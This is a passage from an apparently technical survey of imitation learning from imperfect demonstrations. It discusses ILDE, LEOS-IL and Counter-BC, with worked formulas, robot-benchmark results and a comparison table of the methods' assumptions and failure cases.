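Even with half the demonstrated actions random, ILDE scored more than five times as much as the undamaged demonstrator, which supports the paper's claim of robustness. But a method whose score hardly changes when half the demonstration is random can't be learning much about what the demonstrator wanted. Training the curiosity network on purely random play, as a control, would show how much the demonstration contributes, if anything.

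Longer survival may explain part of ILDE's result. None of ILDE's three rewards can be negative, so a longer game nearly always earns more reward. In Beam Rider, the survival-only agents from the D-REX experiments scored nearly three times as much as ILDE's demonstrator. This comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but it suggests that beating a weak Beam Rider player doesn't require knowing the player's aims.

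Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE's success depends partly on whether seeking novelty happens to match a task's true reward, and that its gains on simulated robots were smaller. ILDE would be a poor choice for training a robot to hold a tray level, because that task doesn't reward novelty.

### Working out who is skilled

Suppose instead that several people recorded the same task, and nobody knows which of them is any good. This is the starting point of LEOS-IL, which keeps correcting its reward as the learner improves. Before any of that, Pan and colleagues have to find the good actions in the recordings. They model demonstrator $i$'s data as a mixture:

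$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho^*(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{sub}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho^*$ and $\rho_{sub}$ are the distributions of state-action pairs produced by one good policy and one poor policy. People differ only in $\alpha_i$, their share of good behaviour.

The names on the recordings then become useful. If an action is typical of the skilled demonstrators and rare among the others, it is probably a good one. So Pan and colleagues train a classifier to guess who produced each state-action pair. Let $f$ be the probability that a pair is good, supposing that good and poor pairs are equally common, and let $\mu_i$ be demonstrator $i$'s share of the data. The probability that the pair came from demonstrator $i$ is

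$$P(i\,|\,s,a)=\frac{\mu_i\big[\alpha_i f+(1-\alpha_i)(1-f)\big]}{\sum_j\mu_j\big[\alpha_j f+(1-\alpha_j)(1-f)\big]}$$

If two demonstrators recorded equal amounts of data and have skills of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula for the first simplifies to $0.1+0.8f$. If the classifier assigns a 74% probability that a pair came from the first demonstrator, then $f=0.8$. If both have the same skill, the formula gives 50% whatever $f$ is, so the names carry no information.

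The skills are unknown too, so LEOS-IL starts with random guesses, trains $f$, re-estimates each $\alpha_i$ as the share of that person's pairs with $f$ above 0.5, and repeats. Sometimes the estimates converge to nearly the same value for everyone, and the algorithm then starts again with new guesses.

Swapping the good and poor policies and replacing every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ leaves the mixtures unchanged. The method can therefore sort the actions into two groups but can't determine which group is the good one, however much data it has. Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check the labels of five state-action pairs, and flip all the labels if most of the five are wrong. On the Ant robot, a single check worked about as well. D-REX gets the equivalent information by assuming that its clone beats random behaviour.

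### When every demonstrator is poor

The hardest test had six demonstrators, and only 5% to 15% of each one's data came from the good policy. The table compares LEOS-IL with GAIL trained on all the data and with GAIL trained on only the good data, which nobody could pick out in practice.

| Task | Average of the data | GAIL, all data | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good part only | Good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
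| Ant | 1,816 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,222 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 71 | 37 | 195 | 244 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 1,063 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 | 5,639 |

LEOS-IL scored well above the average of the data on all four robots. On HalfCheetah, it also beat the return of about 5,800 obtained by mixing the two policies' returns in the best demonstrator's proportions. It never beat the good policy, whose behaviour was already in the recordings. In the terms that Brown and colleagues set out for D-REX, it surpassed the average but not the best. This fits its aim of recovering the good policy rather than improving on it.

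Sorting the data was difficult here. With demonstrator skills of 0.15 and 0.05, a pair known to be good has a 75% probability of coming from the better demonstrator, and a pair known to be poor has a 47% probability, a much smaller contrast than 90% and 10%. At first, only 43% to 79% of the pairs that LEOS-IL labelled good were actually good. Its online refinement raised this to between 88% and almost 100%.

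Pan and colleagues describe the method as almost unsupervised, but they also supplied the share of the data to treat as good. LEOS-IL keeps this share fixed at each round, and they set it to the true average, 10%. On Ant, a setting of 5% did no harm, but a setting of 20% cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757, slightly below the average return in the data. This suggests that a low guess is safer when the right share is unknown.

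The test data also match the model exactly. All six demonstrators drew on the same two policies, so they differed only in quality. Real people differ in style too. If one driver brakes early and another takes corners wide, a classifier can identify them by these habits, and LEOS-IL may treat a difference in style as a difference in skill.

### What people meant to do

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, start from a more generous view of the demonstrator. They suppose that a person intends a good action $a^*$ but actually makes the movement $a=a^*+\text{error}$, because joysticks are awkward and attention slips. Their method, Counter-BC, treats every action within a radius $\Delta$ of the recorded one as something the person might have meant. Calling this set $C(s,a)$, the loss is

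$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}\hat\pi_\theta(a'|s)\,\log\pi_\theta(a'|s)$$

where $\hat\pi_\theta$ is the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. The loss is low when the policy confidently picks one action inside the set, and it doesn't matter which. With $\Delta=0$ only the recorded action is left, and the loss is that of ordinary cloning.

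The freedom helps because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Suppose that in three nearly identical states a person steers by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With $\Delta=0.2$, the acceptable ranges are 0 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.5. All three contain 0.35, so the policy can output that value throughout instead of reproducing the wobble. If $\Delta$ is too large, almost any simple policy stays within the ranges, including ones that ignore the task. In tests with real human data, performance rose with $\Delta$ at first and then fell, sometimes below that of ordinary cloning. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 for actions scaled to a maximum length of 1.

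Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC by having twenty people use a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey, recording two minutes of play from each. They then trained policies on between 10 and 160 seconds of the pooled data. Over 50 rounds of training, the Counter-BC robots hit the puck significantly more often than robots trained with ordinary behaviour cloning or two other methods for imperfect data. Sagheb and Losey did not compare the robots with the twenty people, so the study does not show that any robot surpassed its demonstrators.

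Counter-BC can only improve on the demonstrator to a limited extent because it looks for actions close to the recorded ones. It can correct inconsistent errors, but it won't discover a very different way to do the task. If the demonstrator always errs in the same direction, the simplest explanation of the recorded actions includes the error. The method also handles a choice between two good options badly. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy will probably settle on one side, and if the people have different goals, it is likely to learn only one of them.

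Huo and colleagues name disturbed actions and misjudged rewards among the main causes of poor demonstrations. Counter-BC deals with disturbed actions, and LERP deals with misjudged rewards. However, LERP still ranks noisy runs, so it belongs with D-REX.

### Choosing an assumption

Human rankings suit cases where the recordings differ visibly in quality and someone has time to watch them. This is the only method here in which a person directly judges which behaviour is better. Noise-based ranking is suitable when there are one or two recordings of a mediocre but competent demonstrator, a simulator is available, and nobody is available to rank behaviour.

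Curiosity suits games and other tasks in which progress keeps revealing something new, especially if the recording is too short to learn much else from. LEOS-IL is meant for large collections from many contributors and requires knowing who made each recording. Counter-BC is worth trying when the data are fixed, the robot can't practise and the main problem is clumsy control. It could also supply the clone for D-REX, which would then start further above random behaviour.

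| Method | Assumption | Extra data needed | Must it act in the environment? | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rankings (T-REX) | People can tell which run is better | A ranking or pairwise choices | Yes, to train the policy | The runs are too alike to rank, or a misleading feature rises with quality |
| Noise-based ranking (D-REX) | More random actions make behaviour worse | None, apart from do-nothing runs on Atari | Yes, to record noisy runs and train the policy | The clone is no better than random, gets stuck or has regular bad habits |
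| Curiosity (GIRIL, ILDE) | Unfamiliar states bring reward | None | Yes, for 50 million steps on Atari | The task rewards staying in familiar states |
| Differences in skill (LEOS-IL) | Everyone mixes the same good and poor behaviour in different proportions | Names on the recordings, one to five expert checks and a cautious guess at the share of good data | Yes, for about 3 million steps on the robots | Everyone is equally skilled, or people differ in style |
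| Human error (Counter-BC) | The intended action is close to the recorded one | None, but someone must choose Δ | No | Errors are consistent, or people have different goals |
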